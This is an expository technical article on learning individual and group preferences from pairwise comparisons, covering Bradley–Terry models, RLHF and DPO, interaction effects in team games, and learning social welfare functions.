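# Learning group preferences from pairwise comparisons

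## What is compared, and whose preference is learned

Learning group preferences from pairwise comparisons is a problem in both machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two options is better. A learner, usually a statistical model or a neural network, uses many such judgements to estimate what the judges want, and an AI system can then act on the estimate. Developers of language models rely heavily on such data. The problem gets harder when each option affects several people or when the judges disagree, because a choice between two options omits much of the information needed to make a sensible decision for a group.

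Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share an assistant that plans their Saturdays. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a similar product, in which several people share a conversation with one assistant, and suggests using it to plan a weekend trip or find a restaurant that suits everyone's tastes. This Saturday there is a pub quiz, and each friend can go or stay at home. A plan has to specify a group outcome, which is a complete description of what happens to all three friends. Here there are eight possible outcomes, from nobody going to everybody going.

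The word "pairwise" has two meanings in this setting. A pairwise comparison is a choice between two options, as when the assistant asks Ana whether she prefers the plan in which all three go or the plan in which only she and Ben go. A pairwise interaction is an effect that two members have together, as when Ana enjoys an evening more if Ben is there. A comparison between two options can involve any number of members. Suppose the quiz admits only teams of three, and Ana values a full team but thinks every incomplete turnout is worth exactly as much as nobody going. No sum of effects of single members and pairs can describe her preference, because all those effects would have to be zero, which would make the full team worth nothing too. The interaction order of a preference is the largest number of members whose joint presence matters in a way that smaller subsets do not explain. Ana's preference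 has order three, even though she can express it by choosing between two plans.

"Group preference" is just as ambiguous. It can mean one person's preference about a group, such as Ana's ranking of the eight plans, which may reflect concern for the others, such as not wanting Chloe to be alone at home. It can also mean the combined preference of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The three may rank the plans differently, so somebody must choose a rule for combining their rankings. A learner that studies only Ana is learning the first kind of preference. If it studies all three, it can learn each person's ranking, but it can't determine from any amount of data how much Chloe's wishes should count against Ben's.

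Current assistants have few mechanisms for either task. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that training data normally place every instruction under a single user role, and that training typically reduces preferences to one number per response. They instead describe a shared assistant as choosing an action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' separate utilities, within rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 language models on tasks with several users and found that the models often failed to keep their priorities stable once the users' aims conflicted. Because they supplied the weights and rules, the tests measured whether a model can follow a given way of combining users' utilities, and left open where the weights should come from.

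### Utilities and what choices reveal about them

A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person, in that person's own judgment. Ordinal information gives only the order of a person's utilities, for example that Ana prefers a concert to a picnic. Cardinal information also gives the sizes of the gaps, such as whether she prefers the concert slightly or enormously. A social welfare function is a rule that turns all members' utilities into one value for the group. One such rule adds the utilities, and another, called Nash welfare, multiplies them.

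Suppose the picnic gives each of the three friends a utility of 2, while the concert gives Ana 3, Ben 2 and Chloe 1. Adding the utilities gives a tie at 6, but Nash welfare multiplies them and favours the picnic, 8 to 6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of options to show that reasonable welfare functions can rank options differently. If Ana's utility from the concert rises to 300, both rules favour the concert, although everyone's ordinal preferences are unchanged: Ana still prefers the concert, Ben is indifferent and Chloe prefers the picnic. Both rules therefore require cardinal information, and adding utilities also requires some reason to think that one unit for Ana counts as much as one unit for Chloe.

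Whether comparisons can supply that information is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. More data reduces sampling error, but it can't determine a quantity that isn't identifiable. For example, if Ana always says she prefers the concert, asking her a million times won't show how strongly she prefers it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

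Most preference learning gets its cardinal information from the fact that people do waver. The standard model is due to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It gives every option $A$ a score $s_A$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

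$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A-s_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the picnic has a score of 1.405 and the concert a score of 1, the gap is 0.405. Since $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, the model predicts that the picnic wins 60% of the comparisons ($1.5/2.5$). A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 0.81 means a win rate of about 69%.

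Adding 100 to both scores leaves their gap at 0.405. The choice probabilities also stay the same, because the factor $e^{100}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Comparisons may therefore identify the differences between scores, but they cannot identify the scores' overall level. Analysts fix that level by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, so a score of zero does not mean that an option is neutral, or that a person would be equally happy with no outing at all.

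One way to motivate the formula is to suppose that a person perceives each option's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model thus treats the frequency of choice as a measure of strength of preference, which is a substantial assumption. If someone always picks the picnic, the fitted gap in scores grows towards infinity, even if their preference is mild but consistent.

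The model also ties the win rates of different pairs together. If the picnic beats the concert 60% of the time and the concert beats the cinema 60% of the time, the picnic must beat the cinema about 69% of the time. As Fang and colleagues note, $n$ options have $n(n-1)/2$ separate win rates, but the model has only $n-1$ free numbers to reproduce them. For the eight quiz plans, that makes 28 win rates and seven free numbers. The model cannot fit a circular pattern, in which each option beats the next as in rock–paper–scissors. But the formula does not restrict how a plan's score depends on its members, so it can represent Ana's preference for a full team by giving one high score to the plan in which all three go and the same lower score to each of the other seven.

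To fit the scores, the learner minimises the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people actually made:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\left(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}}\right).$$

If the picnic's score is 0.405 higher than the concert's, each choice of the picnic adds 0.51 to the loss and each choice of the concert adds 0.92. If 60 of 100 answers favour the picnic, this gap minimises the total loss. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the true win rates, minimising this loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The choice of questions can then change the learned scores even if nobody's preferences change.

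### From comparisons to a trained policy

A language model can give endlessly many responses, so developers can't keep a separate score for each. Instead, they train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. People called annotators make the comparisons used as its training data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to large neural networks. Annotators watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. They fitted a reward function with the Bradley–Terry formula, allowing for a 10% chance that the annotator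 answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice. Most of the tasks needed at most a few hours of human time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the method into the pipeline that became standard for language models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, from six pairs for four responses to 36 for nine, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs with the logistic loss. Finally they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to train the policy. A policy, written $\pi$, gives for every prompt $x$ a probability to each response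 $y$. The training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood after the imitation stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty the policy tends to drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

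Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward function, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. That relation also works backwards. Given a policy, one can calculate the reward function for which it would be the best policy:

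$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a logistic loss written entirely in terms of the policy, which ordinary gradient training can minimise directly on the comparisons. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage. It still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the whole problem of combining annotators who disagree remains, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

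Because the term cancels, a learner can also shift all the scores for one prompt up or down by the same amount without changing the predicted choices or the best policy. Rawat gives an example about whether to replace an engine. At low mileage, the true reward is 1.0 for keeping the engine and −0.5 for replacing it; at high mileage, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.5. The rewards calculated back from the best policy are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gaps between keeping and replacing are still 1.5 and 0.7, but keeping the engine now seems slightly better at high mileage than at low, when it is actually worse. Similarly, the assistant can learn what to do on a rainy Saturday and on a sunny one from comparisons among plans for each day, without learning which of the two Saturdays the friends would rather have.

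### What decides how much the assistant can learn

What the assistant can learn depends on what it puts in each option. If it asks Ana only whether she would like to go to the quiz, she has to guess what Ben and Chloe will do. Her answers will then mix her preferences with her guesses, and no number of them would isolate the value she places on a full team. If each option says what all three friends will do on one Saturday, she no longer has to guess. But even these options may be too narrow if Ana wants the friends to take turns choosing, because the right plan for this week then depends on other weeks. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such preferences inseparable and show that comparisons of single cases can miss them.

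The model's assumptions matter just as much. A learner that scores each plan by adding separate terms for Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot represent the team-of-three preference, however good the data. Dropping that restriction does not make the learner neutral among people. Halpern and colleagues report that when a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for every option is fitted to the pooled answers of people who disagree, it ranks the options by Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the option to a randomly drawn rival.

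It also matters whether the assistant knows who gave each answer. Suppose Ana and Ben always choose the picnic over the concert, and Chloe always chooses the concert. If the assistant pools an equal number of answers from each of them, the picnic wins two comparisons out of three, which gives a score gap of 0.69. One undecided person who picks the picnic two times in three produces the same gap. If the answers had names attached, repeating the question a few times would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

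We also can't tell from agreement rates in real training data whether annotators disagree by mistake or because their views differ. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That rate would arise if they all shared one view and each answered against it by mistake about 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and about 16% of them held the opposite view on each question.

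## Learning interactions among members by comparing whole outcomes

Ana's preference for a full quiz team has interaction order three, but the assistant can still learn it from choices between two plans. To do so, it must ask about the plan in which everyone goes and use a model that can represent a three-way effect.

Let $f(S)$ be Ana's utility when exactly the friends in the set $S$ go to the quiz, with $f(\emptyset)=0$ if nobody goes. Every function of this kind is a sum of terms, one for each non-empty subset of the friends who go:

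$$f(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S} v(T).$$

The term for one friend is the value of that friend going alone. The term for Ana and Ben is the value of the two going together minus their two single terms. The term for the trio is the trio's value minus the three single terms and the three pair terms. These subtractions always give exactly one value per term, so the expansion does not restrict what Ana may want unless a modeller sets some terms to zero. A model of order one keeps only the single terms, and a model of order two also keeps the pair terms.

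Suppose the outing is worth 1 to Ana if all three friends come and 0 otherwise. If the assistant asks only about plans in which at most two friends go, there are seven plans, counting the one in which nobody goes, and 21 possible questions. Ana answers every question with a tie, as would someone who didn't care about outings at all. But if the assistant asks her to compare all three going with only Ana and Ben going, she picks all three, which distinguishes her from the indifferent person.

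The ties make every single and pair term zero, so only the term for the trio can explain this answer, and its value is 1. Without the ties, the answer could mean that Ana likes having Chloe there.

The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten friends have 10 single terms and 45 pair terms, or 55 up to order two. Adding the 120 trios brings the total to 175, and including every nonempty subset brings it to 1,023. As Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, a model with all $2^n-1$ terms for $n$ members can represent any ranking of the sets, but the learner then has to determine the value of every term. Asking about every pair of turnouts isn't practical either, because ten friends have 1,024 possible turnouts, which form 523,776 pairs.

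### What consistent answers leave open

If Ana never wavers, her answers show only the order of her utilities. Any rising transformation, meaning a function that always turns a larger number into a larger number, leaves that order intact. Such a transformation can create interaction terms or remove them. Imagine that a plan's value is a product, with a factor of 2 if Ana goes, 3 if Ben goes and 4 if Chloe goes. The plan with all three is worth 24 and the plan with nobody is worth 1. Subtracting 1 from every value, so that the empty plan is worth zero, and then expanding gives a term of 6 for the trio. But the logarithm of the product is $\log 2+\log 3+\log 4$, a sum of single terms with no interactions at all. Both functions rank the eight plans identically, so no answer from Ana could favour one over the other. (Power-mean welfare functions, which weigh one person's welfare against another's,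 rely on a similar link between products and sums.)

With noiseless data, the meaningful interaction order is the lowest one among all the utility functions that fit the answers. It is one in the product example. It is three for the full quiz team, because an increasing transformation preserves ties, and the ties require every lower-order term to be zero.

The Bradley–Terry model converts choice frequencies into differences between scores, but this cardinal information comes from the assumed theory of noise as much as from the answers. Suppose the assistant repeatedly asks Ana to compare all three going with only Ben and Chloe going. If the products are her scores, the gap is $24-12=12$, and she should pick the smaller group about six times in a million. If the logarithms are her scores, the gap is $\log 2$, and she should pick the full group two times in three. Under this model, a rate of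 two in three would therefore seem to rule out the interaction. But if Ana instead chooses each plan with a probability proportional to its value, the product predicts a rate of $24/(24+12)$, which is also two in three. The same frequencies fit an additive utility under one theory of noise and a utility with a three-way interaction under the other.

Predicting Ana's next choice is often easier than recovering her terms. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats the two aims separately for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. A learner that can't choose its comparisons can efficiently learn to predict new answers, but for a large class of data distributions it can't recover the weights without strong assumptions, even when every answer is free of error. If it can choose the comparisons, it can learn the weights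 too. A utility with a fixed list of subset terms is also a weighted sum, with one feature for each subset, so a learner that predicts Ana's choices well may still have the wrong interaction terms.

### Learning to compare sets

Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, take prediction as the goal. Their learner receives sets drawn at random from some distribution, can ask which of any two of them is better, and always gets a correct answer. It then has to produce a comparator, a rule that predicts the better of two new sets. They call a class of utility functions comparator-learnable with separation $\alpha$ if an efficient algorithm can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a comparator $g$ for which

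$$\Pr_{S,S'}\left[\alpha f(S)\le f(S') \text{ and } g \text{ predicts } f(S)>f(S')\right]\le \varepsilon.$$

The separation $\alpha$ is the factor by which the values of two sets must differ before a comparator's mistake counts. With $\alpha=1$, every mistake counts. With $\alpha=10$, a mistake counts only if one set is worth at least ten times as much as the other.

Their algorithm uses some of the sampled sets as landmarks, which work like marks on an unnumbered ruler:

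1. Pick $m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}$ of the sampled sets at random as landmarks, and sort them from worst to best by asking for comparisons. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, this takes about 92 landmarks.
2. For each pair of landmarks, collect the other sampled sets that are no better than the lower landmark or no worse than the higher one.
3. Look for a separator, which is a weight for each member and a threshold. The weights of the members in each low set must add up to less than the threshold, and those in each high set to more. Keep the pair of landmarks if such a separator exists.
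4. Discard a pair of landmarks if another surviving pair lies inside it in the ordering.
5. To compare two new sets, search the surviving separators for one that puts the two sets on opposite sides of its threshold, and predict that the set on the high side is better.

The method works for any class of functions that a weighted sum of members, possibly raised to some power, approximates to within a factor of $\alpha$. If two landmarks differ by more than that factor, the approximating weights must order them correctly, so a separator exists. Comparisons don't show how far apart two landmarks are, so the algorithm tries every pair, about 4,200 in this example. Step 4 deals with pairs of landmarks so far apart that both new sets could fall between them. The training data don't constrain a separator in that gap, so its output there would be arbitrary.

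The rest of the proof shows that there are enough landmarks. It divides the range of values into $1/\varepsilon$ bands, each containing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the randomly drawn sets. With high probability, every band contains a landmark. Two new sets that differ by more than the factor $\alpha$ then almost always have a suitable pair of landmarks between them. The exceptions are pairs of sets whose bands lie right at the boundary of that factor, which are only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs of bands.

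How well this works depends on the kind of preference. The sample sizes here omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are growth rates, and a developer can't use them to work out how many sets to collect.

| Kind of preference | Meaning | Separation | Sampled sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | A set is worth at most the sum of its parts | about $\sqrt n$ | $n/\varepsilon^3$ |
| XOS | The value is the highest of several additive valuations | about $\sqrt n$ | $n/\varepsilon^3$ |
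| Submodular | A member adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it | at most $\sqrt n$ | $n/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Submodular with curvature $\kappa$ | As above, where $\kappa=0$ means fully additive | smaller of $\sqrt n$ and $1/(1-\kappa)$ | $n/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Coverage | Each member covers some ground, and the value is the total covered | $1+\varepsilon$ | $n^3/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Interactions up to order $k$ | No terms for subsets larger than $k$ | 1 | $n^k/\varepsilon^2$ |

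For 100 members, a separation of $\sqrt n$ means the guarantee covers only pairs in which one set is worth at least ten times as much as the other. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with a polynomial-size sample can achieve a separation much below $n^{1/3}/\log n$ for submodular functions, or $\sqrt n/\log n$ for XOS functions. They construct a huge family of sets in which every way of labelling the sets high or low matches some valid function, so a learner that has seen some of the sets can only guess about the rest.

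Ana's full-team preference falls outside most of these classes, because the trio is worth more than the sum of its parts. The class with interactions up to order $k$ includes it and needs no separation. Balcan and colleagues give the learner one extra feature for every subset of up to $k$ members, which makes the utility an exact weighted sum of the features. The landmark algorithm then runs as before. Because any two landmarks of different value now have a separator, the algorithm only has to try neighbouring ones, and this reduces the dependence on accuracy from $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$. (Their features record whether at least one member of a subset is present, while the expansion above requires all of them, but the order is the same. For example, "at least one of Ana and Ben" equals "Ana" plus "Ben" minus "both".) In one of their examples, a stamp collector values stamps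 from the same series more when they are together, so the order is at most the size of the largest series.

The price is the factor $n^k$. With interactions up to order three, it is 1,000 for ten members and a million for 100.

The guarantee is also an average over randomly drawn pairs, so a comparator can meet it and still miss preferences that depend on several members together. Suppose Ana has ten friends in her group and cares only about whether all ten come. If the sampler includes each person with probability one half, the full group turns up once in 1,024 draws on average. A comparator that treated all plans as equal would be wrong on only about 0.2% of pairs, so it would meet a 1% error target without learning anything about Ana's preference.

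Choosing the questions deliberately can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the outing is worth 1 if a certain trio among the ten is present and 0 otherwise, and the assistant knows this but not which trio. It can ask Ana to compare an outing of all ten people with each of the ten outings that leave one person out. She has a preference only when the missing person belongs to the trio, so ten answers identify it. Balcan and colleagues show that $3n/2$ well-chosen comparisons are enough to learn the whole function when the outing is instead worth 1 if at least one of certain people comes. Both methods require knowing the form of the preference in advance.

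### Evidence from team games

Each result of a team game, like each of Ana's choices, is a comparison between two groups in which one comes out ahead. Comparisons of joint behaviour by AI agents that train together have the same form. Sports and online games supply far more of this data than anyone has collected about group outings, and researchers have used them to test models of interaction.

The simplest models add up individual contributions. Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, give each player $i$ a score $s_i$ and put the team totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

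$$P(I \text{ beats } J)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in I}s_i-\sum_{j\in J}s_j\Big).$$

Adding scores is the same as multiplying the strengths $e^{s_i}$. An older model by Huang and colleagues, which *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) also uses, adds the strengths instead. If two players with strengths 2 and 3 meet a player with strength 4, multiplying gives the pair a 60% chance of winning ($6/10$) and adding gives it 56% ($5/9$). The difference matters more for a weak player, because a teammate with strength 0.5 halves the product but still increases the sum. Only the multiplying model can therefore describe someone who makes a group worse.

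In the multiplying model, a score of zero also has a meaning, which is that the member's presence makes no difference. This is because a constant added to every score cancels when single options are compared but, as Coyette and colleagues note, not when the groups differ in size. But both models rank groups by a sum over their members, so neither can represent the full-team preference.

Coyette and colleagues tried both models on 300 games of the card game Whist, played by 17 people from their own circle. The models' player rankings correlated above 0.9 with each other and with a ranking by plain win rate. The sample was probably too small to show which model is better, and players with fewer than 20 games tended to rank at the top or bottom.

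Matches are less informative than preferences in one respect, because nobody can play on both sides. Cohen, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Mansour (2021), in *Dueling Bandits with Team Comparisons*, study a learner that chooses which teams will meet and tries to find a strong team in as few matches as possible. Suppose four people play doubles and player 1 is the best. Only three matches are possible, and player 1 plays in all of them, with a different partner each time. If player 1's side wins each match 70% of the time, no number of matches will show whether player 2 is better than player 3. The learner can still find a Condorcet winning team, one that is more likely than not to beat each team it could meet. The assistant has an easier task with Ana because it can ask her to compare going with Ben to going with Chloe, and both plans include her.

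Cohen and colleagues also assume that if replacing one player with another improves one team, the same replacement improves every team. Then the number of matches needed for teams of $k$ drawn from $n$ players grows only a little faster than $n+k\log k$, although the number of possible teams is exponential in $k$. The number of matches also grows as the players become harder to tell apart. Chemistry between players would violate the assumption if, for example, Ben were the better partner for Ana but Chloe were the better partner for someone else.

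Li, Cheng and colleagues (2018) modelled interactions between teammates directly in *Learning from Group Comparisons*. Their basic model scores a team by adding one term for each member and one for each pair of members. That is feasible for a few dozen players, but they estimate that 10,000 players would require about 100 million games. Their second model therefore describes each player $j$ by a short vector of learned numbers, $u_j$, and sets the term for players $j$ and $q$ to the product $u_j\cdot u_q$. The model can then estimate how well two people play together even if they have never been on the same team, because it learns each player's vector from games with other teammates. With ten numbers and a single term per player, this model would need about 335,000 parameters for 30,452 players, whereas the basic model would need one for each of 464 million pairs.

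They tested both models on two online games, Heroes of the Storm and Dota 2, in which teams of five players fight each other and each player controls a character called a hero. They treated either the heroes or the players as the members of a team, trained on 80% of the games and predicted the winners of the rest. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and the additive column gives the best result among several models without interactions.

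| Games, and who counts as a member | Members | Additive | All pair terms | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes tournaments, heroes | 54 | 62.90 | 80.59 | 77.84 |
| Heroes tournaments, players | 3,470 | 84.50 | 83.89 | 85.17 |
| Heroes public games, heroes | 62 | 54.34 | 54.45 | 54.75 |
| Heroes public games, players | 7,251 | 54.01 | 53.39 | 55.76 |
| Dota 2, heroes | 113 | 61.64 | 65.34 | 63.72 |
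| Dota 2, players | 30,452 | 65.98 | out of memory | 68.25 |

The gain is almost 18 points for tournament heroes, while the other gains range from 0.4 to 3.7 points. Li and colleagues attribute the large gain to the better teamwork of professionals, who often win through well-timed combinations. In the reviews that NIPS published of *Learning from Group Comparisons* (2018), one reviewer raised this contrast and objected that treating heroes as the members ignores who is controlling them. The objection seems important because an additive model of the players reached 84.5% on the same tournament games, more than the pair model of the heroes. Strong teams may favour particular pairs of heroes, and a random split puts games by the same teams into both the training and the test data. Some of the pair terms may therefore have identified the team instead of measuring how well two heroes combine.

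Another reviewer suspected overfitting, where a model with many parameters fits chance patterns in its training data. The results for players support this, since the model with all pair terms did worse than the best additive model on both sets of Heroes games. Li and colleagues left interactions among three or more members to future work.

*What Drives Team Success?* (2025) looks for teamwork in another way. It first predicts match results from measures of individual skill and familiarity, then uses the difference between the actual and predicted results to define a "team player effect". It also examines how team familiarity relates to success. An effect that belongs to one player regardless of teammates is still a single-member term, whereas familiarity depends on who is playing with whom.

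A neural network doesn't need a list of terms. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), in *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems*, studied people choosing cards one at a time for the game Magic: The Gathering, where a card's value depends heavily on the cards a player already holds. When the most popular card was on offer, players took it 98% of the time, because it fits any deck. They took the second most popular card, which works only in some decks, 77% of the time. The researchers turned about 108,000 card-picking sessions into 218 million comparisons between a chosen card and a rejected one.

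They then trained two kinds of network. One scores each whole set that a choice would produce, much as a reward model scores a response, and can in principle represent interactions of any order. The other takes the existing set as context and learns which card suits it better. Both outperformed the best earlier system, which had picked the same card as the human 48.7% of the time, and the network with explicit context did better of the two. But that network learns only to rank additions to a given set. An assistant built that way could advise Ana on whom to invite next, but would have no basis for comparing two entirely different groups.

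### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Most of these methods give an answer for every pair, even when the data don't settle it. Gilbert and colleagues instead predict that Ana prefers one set to another only if the first set ranks higher under every sufficiently simple explanation of her past answers. Suppose she ranks four possible companions, from best to worst, as Dan, Chloe, Ben and Eve, but hasn't been asked to compare one pair of them with another. Values of 5, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do values of 5, 4, 3 and 1. Dan and Eve together are worth more than Chloe and Ben under the first four values (6 to 5) but less under the second four (6 to 7), so the method doesn't predict which pair she prefers.

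To check a prediction, the method searches all the term values that fit the answers and finds those least favourable to the prediction. If the preferred set still scores higher with those values, the method keeps the prediction. This search is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The method also chooses which interaction terms to allow, using the lowest interaction order that can explain the answers, then the fewest terms, and then the smallest subsets. In one of Gilbert and colleagues' examples, four elements have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a penalty of 10 when the first three occur together. A model with every term up to order three would need 14 numbers, but five are enough. If several explanations are equally simple, the method makes a prediction only when they all give the same result.

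Gilbert and colleagues find the lowest order without listing the possible terms, whose number grows very quickly. They rewrite the problem so that it has one variable per answer, and the terms enter only through the number of small subsets that two plans share. If two plans have five people in common, they share $5+10+10=25$ subsets of up to three people, and a formula gives that number directly. The algorithm tries order one, then order two, and so on, until it reaches an order that fits. Finding the fewest terms is much harder. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

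This caution limits how many comparisons the learner can predict. In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022), Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that with a fixed list of terms, more answers can only add predictions, as long as the model still fits. Adding terms can only remove predictions, never reverse them. A learner that allows for every possible interaction from the start will therefore often make no prediction.

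Preferring simple explanations can also lead to mistakes, as it does with Ana's full-team preference. The method accepts only strict preferences, so it drops her ties, leaving her preference for the full team over each of the other seven plans. An additive model with a positive value for each friend explains all seven answers, so the method selects order one. Every version of that model predicts that Ana would rather have two friends go than one, but she is indifferent. Recording her ties and adding them to the linear program as equations would rule out the additive model and force the order up to three.

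An undecided pair also makes a good next question. Some of the utilities that fit the data favour one option and some favour the other, so Ana's answer will eliminate some of them whichever she prefers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an adaptive procedure for choices between products, which keeps the set of utilities that fit the answers so far and uses it to design the next question. The procedure assumes that people never make mistakes, which is risky because one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true utility or make a learner add an interaction that doesn't exist. The paper also describes a 2013 variant by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows for a limited number of wrong answers, so one mistake by Ana need not mislead the assistant permanently.

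## Learning how a judge weighs one member's welfare against another's

An assistant may know exactly how much each friend would enjoy each plan and still not know which plan to choose, because someone has to decide how much a gain for Ana makes up for a loss to Chloe. Suppose the friends leave that decision to Dan, who isn't going. The assistant can learn how he makes these trade-offs by asking him to choose between plans whose utility to each friend it already knows.

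A common assumption is that the judge's social welfare function is a power mean. For $d$ people with positive utilities $u_1,\dots,u_d$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ that add up to one, it is

$$M_p(u)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i u_i^{p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The weights set how much each person counts, and the exponent $p$ sets the judge's attitude to inequality. With equal weights, $p=1$ gives the average utility, so the judge is utilitarian and ranks plans by total utility. As $p$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks plans by Nash welfare. As $p$ falls towards $-\infty$, the formula approaches the lowest utility in the group, and the judge becomes egalitarian, caring only about the worst-off person. A judge with an exponent above 1 prefers inequality when total utility is fixed.

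### What one answer reveals

Suppose Dan counts everyone equally and prefers a plan with utilities (5, 5, 5) to one with (9, 9, 1). The second plan has the higher average, 6.33, so he isn't utilitarian. Its geometric mean is only 4.33, so he may be following Nash welfare. The power mean of (9, 9, 1) equals 5 when $p$ is about 0.29, and a power mean never falls as $p$ rises, so Dan's exponent must be below 0.29. If he also prefers (9, 9, 1) to (4, 4, 4), his exponent must be above about −0.14. More comparisons with equal plans would narrow the range further.

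Questions with two unequal plans are harder to interpret. If Dan prefers (9, 3, 3) to (7, 7, 2), his exponent could be below about −0.9, because the first plan is better for the worst-off person, or above about 2.25, because it is also better for the best-off person. Both the utilitarian and the Nash judge would choose the second plan.

This works even if Dan always answers consistently. Ana's consistent answers about turnouts showed only the order of her utilities, but Dan's options state the members' utilities, so his choices show how large a gain he demands in exchange for a given loss.

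### Learning the exponent and the weights

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies two versions of the problem. In one, the judge gives every outcome a numerical welfare score, and the learner minimises the squared error of its predictions. In the other, the judge only compares outcomes, and the learner predicts new comparisons. The table shows how fast the number of examples needed grows, both when the learner knows the weights and when it doesn't.

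| What the judge provides | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | $\xi^2$ | $\xi^2 d\log d$ |
| Comparisons without errors | $\log d$ | $d\log d$ |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability $\rho$ | $\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ | $d\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ |
| Comparisons with logistic noise | $\tau_{\max}^2\kappa^2$ | $\tau_{\max}^2\kappa^2 d\log d$ |

Here $\xi$ and $\kappa$ grow with the range of the utilities, and $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest noise parameter that the learner considers. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the learner needs about four times as many answers as it would if all were correct, and if 40% are wrong, about 25 times as many.

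The $\log d$ comes from counting how often answers can change as $p$ rises. For three equally weighted friends, the ranking of two outcomes can switch at most twice. Three questions therefore divide the possible exponents into at most seven ranges, and Dan's answers stay the same within each. But three questions have eight possible sets of answers, so at least one set cannot occur at any exponent. With $d$ people, the largest number of questions for which every set of answers is possible (the VC dimension) grows only like $\log d$, and so does the number of comparisons needed. If the weights are unknown, the learner has $d$ more numbers to find, which raises the growth rate to $d\log d$.

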